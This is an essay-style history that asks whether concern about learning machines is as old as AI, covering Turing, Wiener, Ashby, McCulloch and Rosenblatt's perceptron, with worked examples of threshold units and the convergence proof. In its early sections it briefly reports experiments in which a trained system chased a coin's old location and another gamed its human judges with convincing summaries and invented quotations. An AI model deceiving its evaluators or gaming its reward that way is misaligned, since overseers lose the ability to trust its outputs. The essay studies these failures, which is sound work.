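# Are concerns about the safety of learning machines as old as the field?

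## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm. Most of its literature dates from the last ten years or so, but people who write about it often trace it back much further. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the computer, voiced fears about intelligent machines around 1950. So did Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Many writers conclude from this that the worry is as old as AI itself.

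The claim matters most for machines that learn, because nearly every prominent AI system of 2026 got its abilities by training. These systems descend from the first artificial neurons of the 1940s and from the perceptron, a trainable network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1957.

### The claim in print

The claim usually appears in a sentence or two near the start of a work about something else. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of ways AI could harm whole societies, begins with fiction by the English novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek in 1920. It then moves to Turing in 1951, Wiener in 1960 and the British statistician I. J. Good in 1966. In its summary, Wiener saw the danger in the difficulty of giving a machine a purpose that matches what people want, and Good added that a machine able to improve itself could do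 so fast enough to escape control.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives a longer list, from Butler to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. *History of AI Risk Thought*, on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish, gives much the same history with more science fiction. Most policymakers will have met the version in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks. It says that people have worried about losing control of AI since computer science began, though the subject has drawn more attention only recently, and it gives Turing, Good and Wiener as early examples.

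Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Model Safety*, a survey of research on the systems behind chatbots, that early AI researchers concentrated on algorithms and particular tasks, "largely neglecting long-term ethical and safety concerns", and that the few who did warn of risks won little attention. Their claim that hardly anybody acted on the warnings is compatible with Critch and Russell's report that somebody gave one, and their own introduction dates concern about intelligent machines to the 1950s, citing Wiener. Their evidence for neglect is thin. They offer a couple of quotations from famous researchers and no count of papers, and they group Wiener with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded his safety institute in 2000, as if the two belonged to one early period.

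Writers in 2025 were divided in the same way. According to *The history of digital ethics* (2025), Wiener "had warned of AI even before the term was coined". In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) begin their sketch of the field's origins with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the sketch doesn't mention Turing, Wiener or Good.

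None of these writers restricts the claim to machines that learn. Butler wrote some eighty years before the first electronic computers. Evidence that people have long feared intelligent machines therefore doesn't show whether they feared machines that change with experience.

### What a learning machine is

A learning machine is one whose behaviour changes with experience, so that its designer does not fix that behaviour in full. The kind that matters most here consists of artificial neurons. An artificial neuron is a very simple calculating unit. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the adjustable strength of that connection), adds up the results and gives an output if the sum passes a threshold. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and threshold θ, the rule is:

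output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1. If both weights are 0.6, one active input contributes 0.6 and two contribute 1.2, so the unit responds only when both inputs are on. If both weights are raised to 1.1, either input is enough. Changing these two numbers changes the rule the unit follows, without anyone rewriting an instruction. In a neural network, learning means that a procedure makes such changes to the weights based on examples. Today's networks have vast numbers of weights and mostly use a smoother rule than the hard threshold, but they also store what they have learned in the weights.

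To program a machine to recognise a handwritten 7, someone has to write down what makes a 7: a bar at the top, a stroke running down from its right end, perhaps a second bar for continental writers. Shi and colleagues describe how systems built from such rules proved hard to extend to new or complicated settings, and how research shifted in the 1980s and 1990s towards methods that find the useful features in data. To train a machine instead, people collect and label many images, then let the procedure adjust the weights until the answers are right. They hope the machine will then generalise, which means responding correctly to images that were not among the examples.

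The designer of a trained machine decides things such as the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of success, but does not write the behaviour. This is why learning raises a safety question of its own. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. At first the coin was always in the same place. When it was moved, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was the one the researchers intended, but during training "get the coin" and "go to that place" earned the same reward, so nothing in the training favoured the rule they had in mind.

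In another experiment, the reward was at fault. People short of time judged an AI system's summaries, and the system began writing summaries that were more convincing but less true, often with invented quotations that the judges believed were real. This is a misspecified objective, a goal given to a machine that differs from what its makers wanted.

A program can pursue a badly chosen objective whether or not it learns, and Wiener's worry about the purpose put into a machine covers both cases. Learning makes a program harder to check. An inspector can read a hand-written rule and object to it, but in a trained network the rule exists only as a mass of numbers, and testing covers only the cases that someone thought to try.

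### When did the field begin?

The field has at least three possible starting dates. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron as a threshold device. In 1956 John McCarthy organised a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and coined the term "Artificial Intelligence" to describe its subject, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts. Rosenblatt's perceptron followed in 1957.

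If the field began in 1943, concern about safety came later, except in the fiction on these lists. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credits warnings to Wiener in 1950 and Turing in 1951, seven and eight years after that date. The date also fits learning machines poorly, because McCulloch and Pitts gave no procedure for training a network from examples.

If the field began in 1956, the same two warnings are older than the field. The remark about Wiener in *The history of digital ethics* relies on this date. But Wiener's subject was cybernetics, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes cybernetics as the dominant programme of the 1940s, aimed mainly at the intelligence of animals, and credits Turing with turning the question towards human thought. Counting cybernetics as part of AI moves the start back to the 1940s, so the warnings date from the field's beginning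 or a little later. If cybernetics is excluded, the warnings came first, but from a neighbouring field, and it remains open whether the people who made AI shared them.

If the field is learning machines, 1957 is the best starting date, because the perceptron was built to be trained. By then Wiener and Turing had written about machines in general and about learning in the abstract. A warning about perceptrons in particular had to come later, and the earliest one by Good on any of these lists is from 1959.

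The choice of text matters as much as the choice of date. Critch and Russell cite Wiener from 1960 and Good from 1966, while *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* cites Wiener from 1950 and Good from 1959. Wiener's warning therefore comes seven years before the perceptron if we use the 1950 text, but after it if we use the 1960 one.

### Reliability and control

"Safety" also covers two different worries. A reliability concern is that a trained system will make harmful errors, or that nobody can check it well enough to rule them out. For example, a program that has learned to read scans from one hospital may misread those from another. A control concern is that a capable machine will pursue ends people do not want and that people will be unable to stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose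 AI, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The published forms of the claim are mostly about control. Critch and Russell write about the risk to humanity, and the *International AI Safety Report* makes its historical remark in a section on loss of control. Concern about reliability has a different history. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with systems that go wrong when their data are noisy or contain outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of systems engineering, in the same tradition as the safety of aircraft and medicines. On their view, an engineer in 1960 who asked whether a trained classifier would still work on smudged letters was already doing safety research.

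Others would not count that engineer. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) identifies a narrower conception of the field, confined wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems, and finds that this conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) that he coined the phrase in 2010. A historian therefore has to search early papers for the problem under other names.

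The two worries overlap. In a video game, the fault in the coin experiment is a harmless reliability failure, but the same fault would be a control problem in a system that could resist correction. Still, evidence for one worry is not evidence for the other. We can't infer from a 1960 paper on error rates that its author feared a takeover, or from an essay on rebellious machines that anyone tested a classifier.

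### Four tests

"As old as the field" can mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Priority is the test of whether someone stated the concern when the field began. To pass, the claim needs a dated text that appeared at or near the chosen starting date, was written by someone who built or theorised about learning machines, and named a harm that follows from the machine's learning. Novels and newspapers would not be enough. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* recalls press reports of the mid-1940s that the new "electronic brains" were about to reduce people to serfs, but those reports are evidence of public alarm, not of what researchers thought. The claim fails on priority if the earliest warnings from inside the field came years late or concerned machines that do not learn.

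The test of uptake is whether researchers of the time worked on the concern. The evidence would be experiments on how trained machines fail, methods for preventing those failures, funding, meetings, and technical papers that other people responded to. A few lectures and essays by famous men would not be enough, however often later authors quote them.

It would be unfair to require that much of the field worked on safety in 1960, because safety is a small part of AI research even now, when governments take it seriously. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to help classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over the six years, 2,182 papers, or about 3%, were on safety. Roytburg and Miller found a similar share using twelve conferences and a different filter. In 2016 *Artificial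 Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* put the proportion of researchers working on the problem at about 1%. A continuing line of work by more than one group would probably be enough to make the claim true. A long silence would count against it. There is a hint of one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose list of prominent names jumps from Good in 1959 to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1986, but such a list may leave out other people.

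The descent test is whether later safety research took its concern from the early texts, so the evidence needed is about who read what. The claim passes if the people who set the modern agenda borrowed a problem, an argument or a term from Wiener, Turing or Good, and if their citations or recollections show it. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, believe that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century had "a profound influence on later thinkers". Roytburg and Miller's account, which begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, leaves that influence out, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace the field to engineering. Naming an early writer in an introduction is weak evidence of influence, because an author can look for predecessors after the work is done. The claim fails this test if later researchers found the problem for themselves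 and discovered the old warnings afterwards.

That outcome would not affect sameness, the test of whether the early concern and the present one are about the same problem, because two people can find the same problem independently. Testing for sameness requires comparing what each writer thought would cause the harm, what the harm would be, and what might prevent it. A shared author or book is not enough. Wiener wrote in 1950 that some people might use machines "helpless by themselves" to control the rest, which is a worry about human rulers. Stuff (2025), in a popular article on the giants of the past, quotes him on a machine that can learn and whose decisions may not be acceptable to us, which is much closer to the present concern about control. The article then says that the physicist Stephen Hawking "had similar concerns" decades later, but does not explain how similar they were.

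Almost any two fears will match if they are described loosely enough. Burden and colleagues call the modern problem of aligning AI with human values a refinement of an old fear that people's creations will turn against them, and they trace that fear to *Frankenstein*. Any early warning would match a description that general. A match is informative only when the description includes the mechanism, such as a reward that two different rules satisfy equally well, or a goal that leaves out something the machine's makers cared about.

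## What was said about the dangers of learning machines before the perceptron?

Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 essay that people were building their own successors and should destroy every machine before the machines became their masters. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots grow in power and kill every human but one.

Scientists took up the subject much later. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) contains a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, and the first scientist on it is the mathematician John von Neumann, for work of 1948 and 1949. The timeline has no entry for 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron. They used logic to study what networks of threshold units could compute, and related the answer to the abstract computing machines that Turing had described in the 1930s.

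Machines normally build things simpler than themselves, but von Neumann argued that above a certain level of complexity, a machine could build others "which are more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He said that this process could become explosive. lukeprog treats this as a forerunner of the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in machine ability that would follow once machines could design better ones. But von Neumann's argument didn't require the machines to learn, and in the passages on the timeline he was describing a property of complicated systems and mentioned no harm.

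### Turing's trainable machines and his warnings

Turing designed a learning machine before he gave any warning about one. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing (1948) proposed "unorganised machines", which begin with almost no organisation and acquire it through training, roughly as a child does. One type was a network of randomly connected on-off units, each of whose next state depends on the states of two others. Turing then put a switch on each connection so that a person could change the network's behaviour by letting signals through or blocking them. Training a perceptron also works by altering connections, though its weights can take many values and Turing's connections had only two settings.

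He worked out training by reward and punishment for a different design, the P-type machine (P for pleasure and pain). This was a modified version of his abstract computer with two extra input lines, one for each signal. Its table of instructions starts out largely blank, and the teacher fills it in as follows:

1. The machine reaches a situation for which its table gives no action.
2. It chooses an action at random, enters the choice in the table as tentative, and carries it out.
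3. If the teacher sends a pain signal, the machine deletes all its tentative entries.
4. If the teacher sends a pleasure signal, it makes all of them permanent.

The teacher therefore shapes the table without writing any of it. But a pleasure signal fixes every tentative entry, including any that played no part in the good result, so the machine can acquire habits that the teacher never meant to reward. Turing wanted to know whether such training could work, and he did not present this weakness as a danger. He mentioned that people resist the idea of thinking machines because they don't want intellectual rivals, but he dismissed that objection as emotional.

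Hardly anyone could have read the report at the time, because it first appeared in print in 1968, so Rosenblatt can't have found Turing's networks in a published source when he designed the perceptron.

Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", reached far more readers. In it he suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, since an adult mind would be too hard to write directly. He added that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, whereas in ordinary computing the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. The teacher's ignorance is what makes trained systems hard to check, and Turing described it seven years before the perceptron. It did not alarm him. He thought intelligent behaviour had to depart somewhat from the strict discipline of calculation,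 so he took a teacher's inability to follow every step as a sign that the method was working.

One of the objections to thinking machines that he answered in the same paper was that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), a summary of the paper, describes his reply as a refusal to take the argument seriously. That reply is logically fair, because an outcome can be dreadful and still be possible. But it leaves open whether the outcome would be dreadful, and in two talks in 1951 Turing came closer to saying that it might be.

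Writers on AI safety usually quote the first of these, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Most of it is about education. Turing again proposed that a teacher should have two keys for signalling pleasure and pain, and argued that fairly crude rules for choosing actions would be enough, because engineers regularly solve problems by crude rules of thumb. Supposing that such machines were possible, he wrote, as lukeprog quotes him, that it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. His reasons were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He compared the result to Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a people has banned machinery for fear of being overtaken by it.

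Turing gave the other talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May. He told listeners that most scientists agreed with Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that a computing machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing accepted this as a description of how people then used computers, since a mathematician planned every calculation. But he argued that people can give an order without knowing its consequences, just as they can plant a seed without understanding germination. He believed that programming a machine to think would be closely related to teaching. He said we should be pleased when the machine surprises us, as we are when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught.

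Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments, by which he meant that many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine. Such a machine might be cleverer than its makers, he said, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would be deeply humbled. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake us, which nobody worries about because they have lived alongside us for so long without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

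The only harm Turing named in his remark about turning off the power was wounded pride. He introduced the remark with "even if", and did not argue that switching a machine off would work or that it would fail. He went further in the comparison with pigs and rats, where he spoke of both danger and humiliation and meant that another kind of being might supersede us. He proposed no safeguard, though, and he closed the talk by recommending that we try to build a thinking machine, because it would help us find out how we ourselves think.

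Turing connected learning with danger only loosely. In both talks, a machine becomes clever through education, and its cleverness threatens us. He did not suggest that the training itself might go wrong, for example that a machine taught with pleasure and pain keys might come to pursue something its teacher did not want. He could have made that argument, since he had said that the teacher cannot see inside the machine and that its behaviour will be surprising, but he treated both as good signs.

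### Wiener: from lost jobs to disobedient machines

Wiener came to learning machines through gunnery. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) describes wartime work on anti-aircraft predictors, devices that estimate where an aircraft will be by the time a shell arrives. In a simplified form, the device adds up the aircraft's recent positions, each multiplied by a number:

predicted position = k₀f(t) + k₁f(t − 1) + k₂f(t − 2) + …

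Here f(t) is the position at time t, and k₀, k₁ and so on are numbers that the designer chooses to minimize the average of (actual position − predicted position)². The best choice depends on how aircraft usually fly. A mathematician can work it out beforehand from records of past flights, but Wiener pointed out that a computer could gather the statistics from its own observations and set the numbers itself. The device would then improve with experience. For this reason he wrote in the 1961 preface to the second edition that "the notion of learning machines is as old as cybernetics itself".

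In that preface Wiener also recalled, correctly, that he had warned of social dangers in 1948. He had long seen that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic plant, with instruments such as photoelectric cells as its senses and motors as its muscles. The first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and he expected a second to devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. An average person might then have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. A website has reprinted the main passage of this warning as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

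Wiener felt that he and his colleagues were in an uncomfortable moral position because they could only hand their work over to the world of Belsen and Hiroshima. He thought suppressing it would leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He had tried to explain the problem to trade union leaders, and he thought the best that scientists could do was make sure the public understood what was coming. He hoped that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh the concentration of power the work contributed to, but he called this a very slight hope.

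None of these dangers depends on learning. A factory run by a fixed program would put the same people out of work and give the same owners more power. So although *Cybernetics* describes a learning machine, its warning is about automation in general.

Wiener brought the two together in *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), an article the *New York Times* had asked him to write on what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. Much of it covers the same ground as the book. Wiener wrote that the new machines could reduce the value of a routine factory worker until he was "not worth hiring at any price". *More On Robots And Humans* (2013) reproduces this line, along with his comparison of the computer to a genie.

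Wiener wrote that a machine will do what we ask it to do, which may not be what we ought to have asked. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. This is the problem of the misspecified objective, and it applies to any powerful machine that follows instructions. Wiener then considered machines whose behaviour changes as they learn from experience. He warned that every degree of independence we give such a machine is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes. He compared these machines to a genie that will not willingly go back into the bottle, and wrote that we have no reason to expect them to be well disposed towards us.

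This is the clearest early statement of a control concern about learning machines in particular. Wiener warned that machines whose behaviour changes with experience gain independence, and that this can lead them to defy what people want. But almost nobody read the essay for more than sixty years. According to dusan (2013), in *Norbert Wiener*, the *New York Times*'s Sunday editor, Lester Markel, was dissatisfied with the draft and asked for another, which Wiener supplied, but the article was not published. io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* mentions more than one request for a rewrite, which would fit the "version 3" label on the scan on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) website. An independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found the text in the MIT archives in December 2012. The *New York Times* ran a long excerpt in May 2013, when Markoff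 (2013), in *M.I.T. Scholar's 1949 Essay on Machine Age Is Found*, reported the discovery. The essay is good evidence of what Wiener thought in 1949, but it can't have influenced anyone who learned of his views from print before 2013.

*The Human Use of Human Beings*, the popular book that Wiener published in 1950, contains a version of the argument. In it he discussed a review of *Cybernetics* in the French newspaper *Le Monde* by a Dominican friar named Dubarle, who had imagined a machine for governing whole societies. Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but that he feared the people who might use it to control the rest.

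A few pages later Wiener asked what would happen if people handed their decisions to a machine. He wrote that a machine that can't learn will be completely literal-minded, and that people should let it decide their conduct only if they have examined the rules it works by and know that those rules are acceptable. If the machine can learn, this precaution is no longer enough, because its decisions will rest on what it has learned since, and they need not be decisions we would have made or could accept. Wiener concluded that people who pass a decision to either kind of machine remain responsible for it. This passage and the reply to Dubarle are both in the 1950 edition, and Wiener kept them in his 1954 revision.

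Wiener was probably thinking of different machines in the two passages, which seem to conflict because he denies in one that machines will seize control and warns in the other that they may not do as we wish. The reply to Dubarle concerns what people could build in 1950. The later passage states a principle that would apply to any learning machine to which people entrust important decisions, however modest its abilities. Unlike Turing's warnings of the following year, it doesn't depend on the machine being cleverer than its makers.

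Wiener's argument was short, and he gave no example of a machine that had learned the wrong thing. He developed it in a 1960 article and a 1964 book, when he could point to working learning programs. In 1950 the public heard mainly the part about jobs. Wiener told a reporter that robot factories would take 10 or 20 years to become established, or less than five if there was a war with Russia.

### Ashby and McCulloch: machines that learn without being told how

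The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had by then built a machine that adapted. Haug (2016) describes him in *The Thinking Machine* as a central figure in postwar British cybernetics. Ashby set out his approach in a 1948 article, "Design for a Brain", and reused the title for a 1952 book. Asaro (1999) lists the article in *Bibliography* under the journal *Electronic Engineering*.

His machine, the homeostat, consisted of four connected units, each with a magnet that swung like a compass needle. The movement of each needle affected the others. If x₁ to x₄ are the distances of the four needles from their central positions, then roughly:

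rate of change of x₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ + a₁₃x₃ + a₁₄x₄

and similarly for the other three. With some values of the numbers a, a push on one needle dies away and all four come to rest. With other values, the disturbance grows. Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position set different values, which he had picked at random. As long as a needle stayed near the centre, its switch did nothing. If the needle swung too far, the switch moved to its next position. If that did not help, it moved again, and so on until the needles settled. Four switches with 25 positions allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

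Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* explains that the homeostat must keep certain "essential variables" within a set range. When one leaves that range, the machine randomly varies whatever else it can control until the variable returns. An experimenter could reverse one of the homeostat's connections while it was running, and it would search for a new stable combination. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's view that his machine acts on its own, whereas an ordinary calculator merely takes orders.

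The homeostat only just meets the definition of a learning machine. It keeps a setting that works and abandons one that fails, but it builds up no knowledge beyond its current setting. It is a simple example of what a designer gives up by letting a machine find its own solution. Ashby chose the permitted range, but the machine stopped at whichever combination first satisfied it. This hardly matters with four needles in a laboratory. lukeprog's timeline of risks has no entry for Ashby.

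McCulloch knew Ashby's work and relied on it. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, an essay in print by 1950, he wrote that a new revolution "threatens us, the thinkers, with technological unemployment", because it would replace brains with machines. He added that competition would compel us to encourage the evolution of these machines. He gave this as the reason for asking his main question, how the nervous system works.

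McCulloch gave his fullest account of learning machines in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* (1952), a paper he read at a conference in New York that September. He imagined machines that play chess against one another. The builder can wire a machine so that it can physically make only legal moves, which McCulloch called being virtuous, or can program the rules into it, which he called being moral. He was most interested in a machine with neither the wiring nor the rules. It has a drive to play and a drive to win, and its opponents stop playing whenever it makes an illegal move, so it learns both the rules and good strategy by trial and error. McCulloch called this machine ethical. He considered such machines free because their makers had neither given them rules of conduct nor built them in a way that ruled out bad behaviour.

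McCulloch saw how a machine that learned the rules of chess from play could go wrong. From ordinary moves it would infer that nobody may move two pieces at once, and the first opponent to castle would contradict that rule. This is the problem of generalization, because however many games the machine had seen, it could never be certain of a rule that a single new game might refute. McCulloch also noticed that if an opponent cheated consistently, the machine would take the cheating to be part of the rules. Since it would learn proper conduct only from the other players, it would behave no better than they did.

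An engineer today would regard both as reliability problems. McCulloch presented them as drawbacks that come with a machine's ability to learn whatever game its society plays, and compared the learned cheating to the behaviour of politicians. He didn't ask what would happen if such a machine were given a more important task than chess.

Towards the end of the paper McCulloch took up von Neumann's argument about machines that build machines. He described a general-purpose computer joined to an assembling machine, which could collect parts from its surroundings, put together a copy of itself and give the copy its program. Since such a machine could learn, he wrote, "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment". Von Neumann had already argued that machines could make more complex machines, and McCulloch added learning. He was making a suggestion about human origins, not giving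 a warning. He went on to propose that people are themselves the product of such a process, "begotten of simpler robots", and that their ethics could be explained in terms of circuits. Later readers have noticed that his sentence about better-adapted machines, taken alone, comes close to describing an intelligence explosion.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop lists neuron nets and self-improvement among its topics, two of the things that would later worry people most. The timeline by lukeprog has no entry between Turing in 1951 and Good in 1959, but this is only weak evidence that the proposal didn't mention danger. Its compiler describes the timeline as incomplete, and it includes only new arguments, so a repetition of Wiener's warning would not have qualified. The organisers could easily have known that warning, because *The Human Use of Human Beings*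 had been on sale for five years.

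## What did Rosenblatt say about the perceptron's risks and limits?

Frank Rosenblatt was a research psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. He had done research on schizophrenia and had come to believe that psychology needed a better account of the physical processes behind memory and perception. The perceptron was his attempt to supply one. He introduced it in "The Design of an Intelligent Automaton" (Rosenblatt, 1958), which filled an issue of his laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*. He published the mathematics in the *Psychological Review* as *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) and the whole theory in a book, *Principles of Neurodynamics* (Rosenblatt, 1962).

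### How a perceptron works

A perceptron that works with pictures deals with each one in three steps:

1. Sensory units, which form the machine's retina, respond to light. Each covers one point and is either on or off.
2. Association units add up signals from the sensory units. Each has connections from points scattered at random over the retina, some of which excite it and some of which inhibit it. If the total reaches the unit's threshold, the unit fires.
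3. Response units add up the signals from the association units. The response with the strongest input wins and suppresses its rivals. One response might stand for "square" and another for "circle".

Experience changes only the strength of the signals from association units to response units. The wiring between the retina and the association units is random and does not change.

Random wiring can work because two similar pictures light up many of the same points and so set off many of the same association units. Learning ties that shared group of units to a response, so a new picture that sets off enough of them gets the same response. Rosenblatt acknowledged that similarity in a simple perceptron of this kind depends on the area two figures share, not on their outlines.

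His laboratory also built a perceptron. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a machine with a camera full of photocells, 512 association units and eight response units. To erase what the machine had learned, an operator turned a switch, waited about ten minutes until they could no longer hear the small electric motors in the association units, and repeated this at the next setting.

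### Training by correcting errors

The procedure that textbooks now teach as perceptron learning changes the weights only after a wrong answer. It came after the articles of 1958, and Hay and colleagues list it among the training methods for the Mark I in 1960. Let x₁ to xₙ be the outputs of the association units, each 0 or 1. The response unit is an ordinary artificial neuron with weights w₁ to wₙ, except that a bias b, equal to −θ, replaces the threshold θ. It therefore gives 1 when the weighted sum plus b is above 0. After a wrong answer, the trainer changes every weight and the bias as follows:

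new wᵢ = old wᵢ + (right answer − output) × xᵢ

new b = old b + (right answer − output)

If the machine outputs 0 when the correct output is 1, the weights of the active inputs go up by 1. If it outputs 1 when the correct output is 0, they go down by 1. The weights of inactive inputs stay the same because those inputs didn't affect the output.

Suppose we want a unit with two inputs to learn OR, which means answering 1 if at least one input is on. The weights and the bias start at 0, and the trainer runs through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11 again and again. Only four presentations lead to a correction:

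| Pass | Inputs | Sum | Output | Right answer | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |

From then on the unit gets every case right, with weights (1, 1) and bias 0. The first correction fixed case 01 but made the unit start getting 00 wrong. This is normal, because each weight or bias affects many cases, so a correction for one can cause an error in another.

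It is therefore not obvious that the corrections ever stop. The convergence theorem, which has its own section in the 1962 book, guarantees that they do if some setting of the weights and bias gets every training example right and the trainer keeps returning to every example. The procedure then reaches such a setting after a finite number of corrections.

The proof is short in its modern form. Write each example as a list x with an extra 1 at the end for the bias, and write v for the list of weights and bias. Let s be +1 if the right answer is 1 and −1 if it is 0, so that every correction adds s times x to v. Write u·v for the number we get by multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. By assumption, some list u of length 1 gets every example right with a margin of at least γ, so that s(u·x) ≥ γ. Each correction then raises u·v by at least γ. It raises the squared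 length of v by at most R², where R is the length of the longest example, because a correction happens only when s(v·x) is zero or negative. After k corrections, starting from zero:

kγ ≤ u·v ≤ |v| ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ R²/γ²

For OR, R² is 3 and the largest possible γ is 1/3, so the perceptron makes at most 27 corrections. It made four in the run above.

The theorem covers only the training examples, not new pictures, and it assumes the trainer's answers are correct. If no setting gets all the examples right, the corrections never stop. While they continue, a trainer who doesn't know γ can't tell whether the machine is learning slowly or will never succeed.

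The standard example of failure is "exclusive or", where the unit should answer 1 if exactly one input is on. That requires b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be greater than 0, which contradicts the last condition. But if the machine also has an association unit that fires only when both inputs are on, the weights 1, 1 and −2 with a bias of 0 solve the problem. What a perceptron can learn therefore depends on its association units. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about what perceptrons with restricted association units cannot do.

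### The rule of 1958

The perceptron of the 1958 articles learned differently. Each association unit had a single "value", which set the strength of all its outgoing signals. When a response occurred, the active units in its source set (the units that sent it signals) gained value, so the same picture was more likely to produce that response again.

This rule did not compare the machine's answer with the right one. To train the machine, an experimenter forced it to give the desired response to each picture, and the rule strengthened that response. Without this forcing, the rule strengthened whatever response the machine gave.

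Rosenblatt compared three versions of the rule. In the alpha system, an active unit gains value and keeps it. In the beta system, a source set gains value at a constant rate, and its units share the gain according to their activity. In the gamma system, active units gain at the expense of inactive units in the same source set, so the total never changes. He also analysed "bivalent" systems, in which an active unit can lose value as well as gain it. An experimenter could then reward right answers and punish wrong ones, much as Turing had proposed with his pleasure and pain signals, and the machine could learn by trial and error.

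### The limits Rosenblatt reported

Rosenblatt was open about how often his machine would be wrong. In the magazine article, he considered a perceptron with 100 association units in each source set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles. According to his theory, it would give the right response with probability 0.92 to a figure it had already seen and 0.85 to a new one. With unlimited training, both probabilities would approach 0.887, so the machine would still get about one figure in nine wrong. More training would improve its answers to new figures but make its answers to old ones slightly worse. Only a larger machine could do better, and Rosenblatt expected the errors to become negligible on a problem this simple with several thousand association units.

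Rosenblatt also wrote that if the perceptron had seen only one square and one circle, it might easily give the wrong answer to a new square, and that it would need a sample of perhaps 100 to 200 figures of each kind to be reliable.

Without a trainer, this perceptron would drift until it gave the same response to everything. Suppose the first figure happens to get response 1. The active units in that response's source set gain value, and because pictures overlap, some of those units also respond to figures of the other class. The next figure is then a little more likely to get response 1, whatever its class, and every repetition adds to the bias. Rosenblatt said that the responses of such a machine "clearly give no information about the environment".

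His remedy was to let the values decay in proportion to their size. He reported a proof that a perceptron with decaying values could be expected to sort the contents of any environment into meaningful classes without human help. But pictures can be sorted in more than one way, and Hay and colleagues say that a machine left to itself will classify on a basis of its own. They list position on the retina, shape, size and frequency of occurrence among the properties that the Mark I might use, so an experimenter who wanted it to separate squares from circles could find that it had separated pictures on the left of the retina from those on the right.

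The recent coin experiment involves the same kind of ambiguity. The builders of the Mark I had noticed that a machine may learn a different distinction from the one people have in mind. They treated this as a procedural matter that a suitable form of training would resolve, and presented spontaneous classification as one of the machine's abilities.

The journal article gives several more limits:

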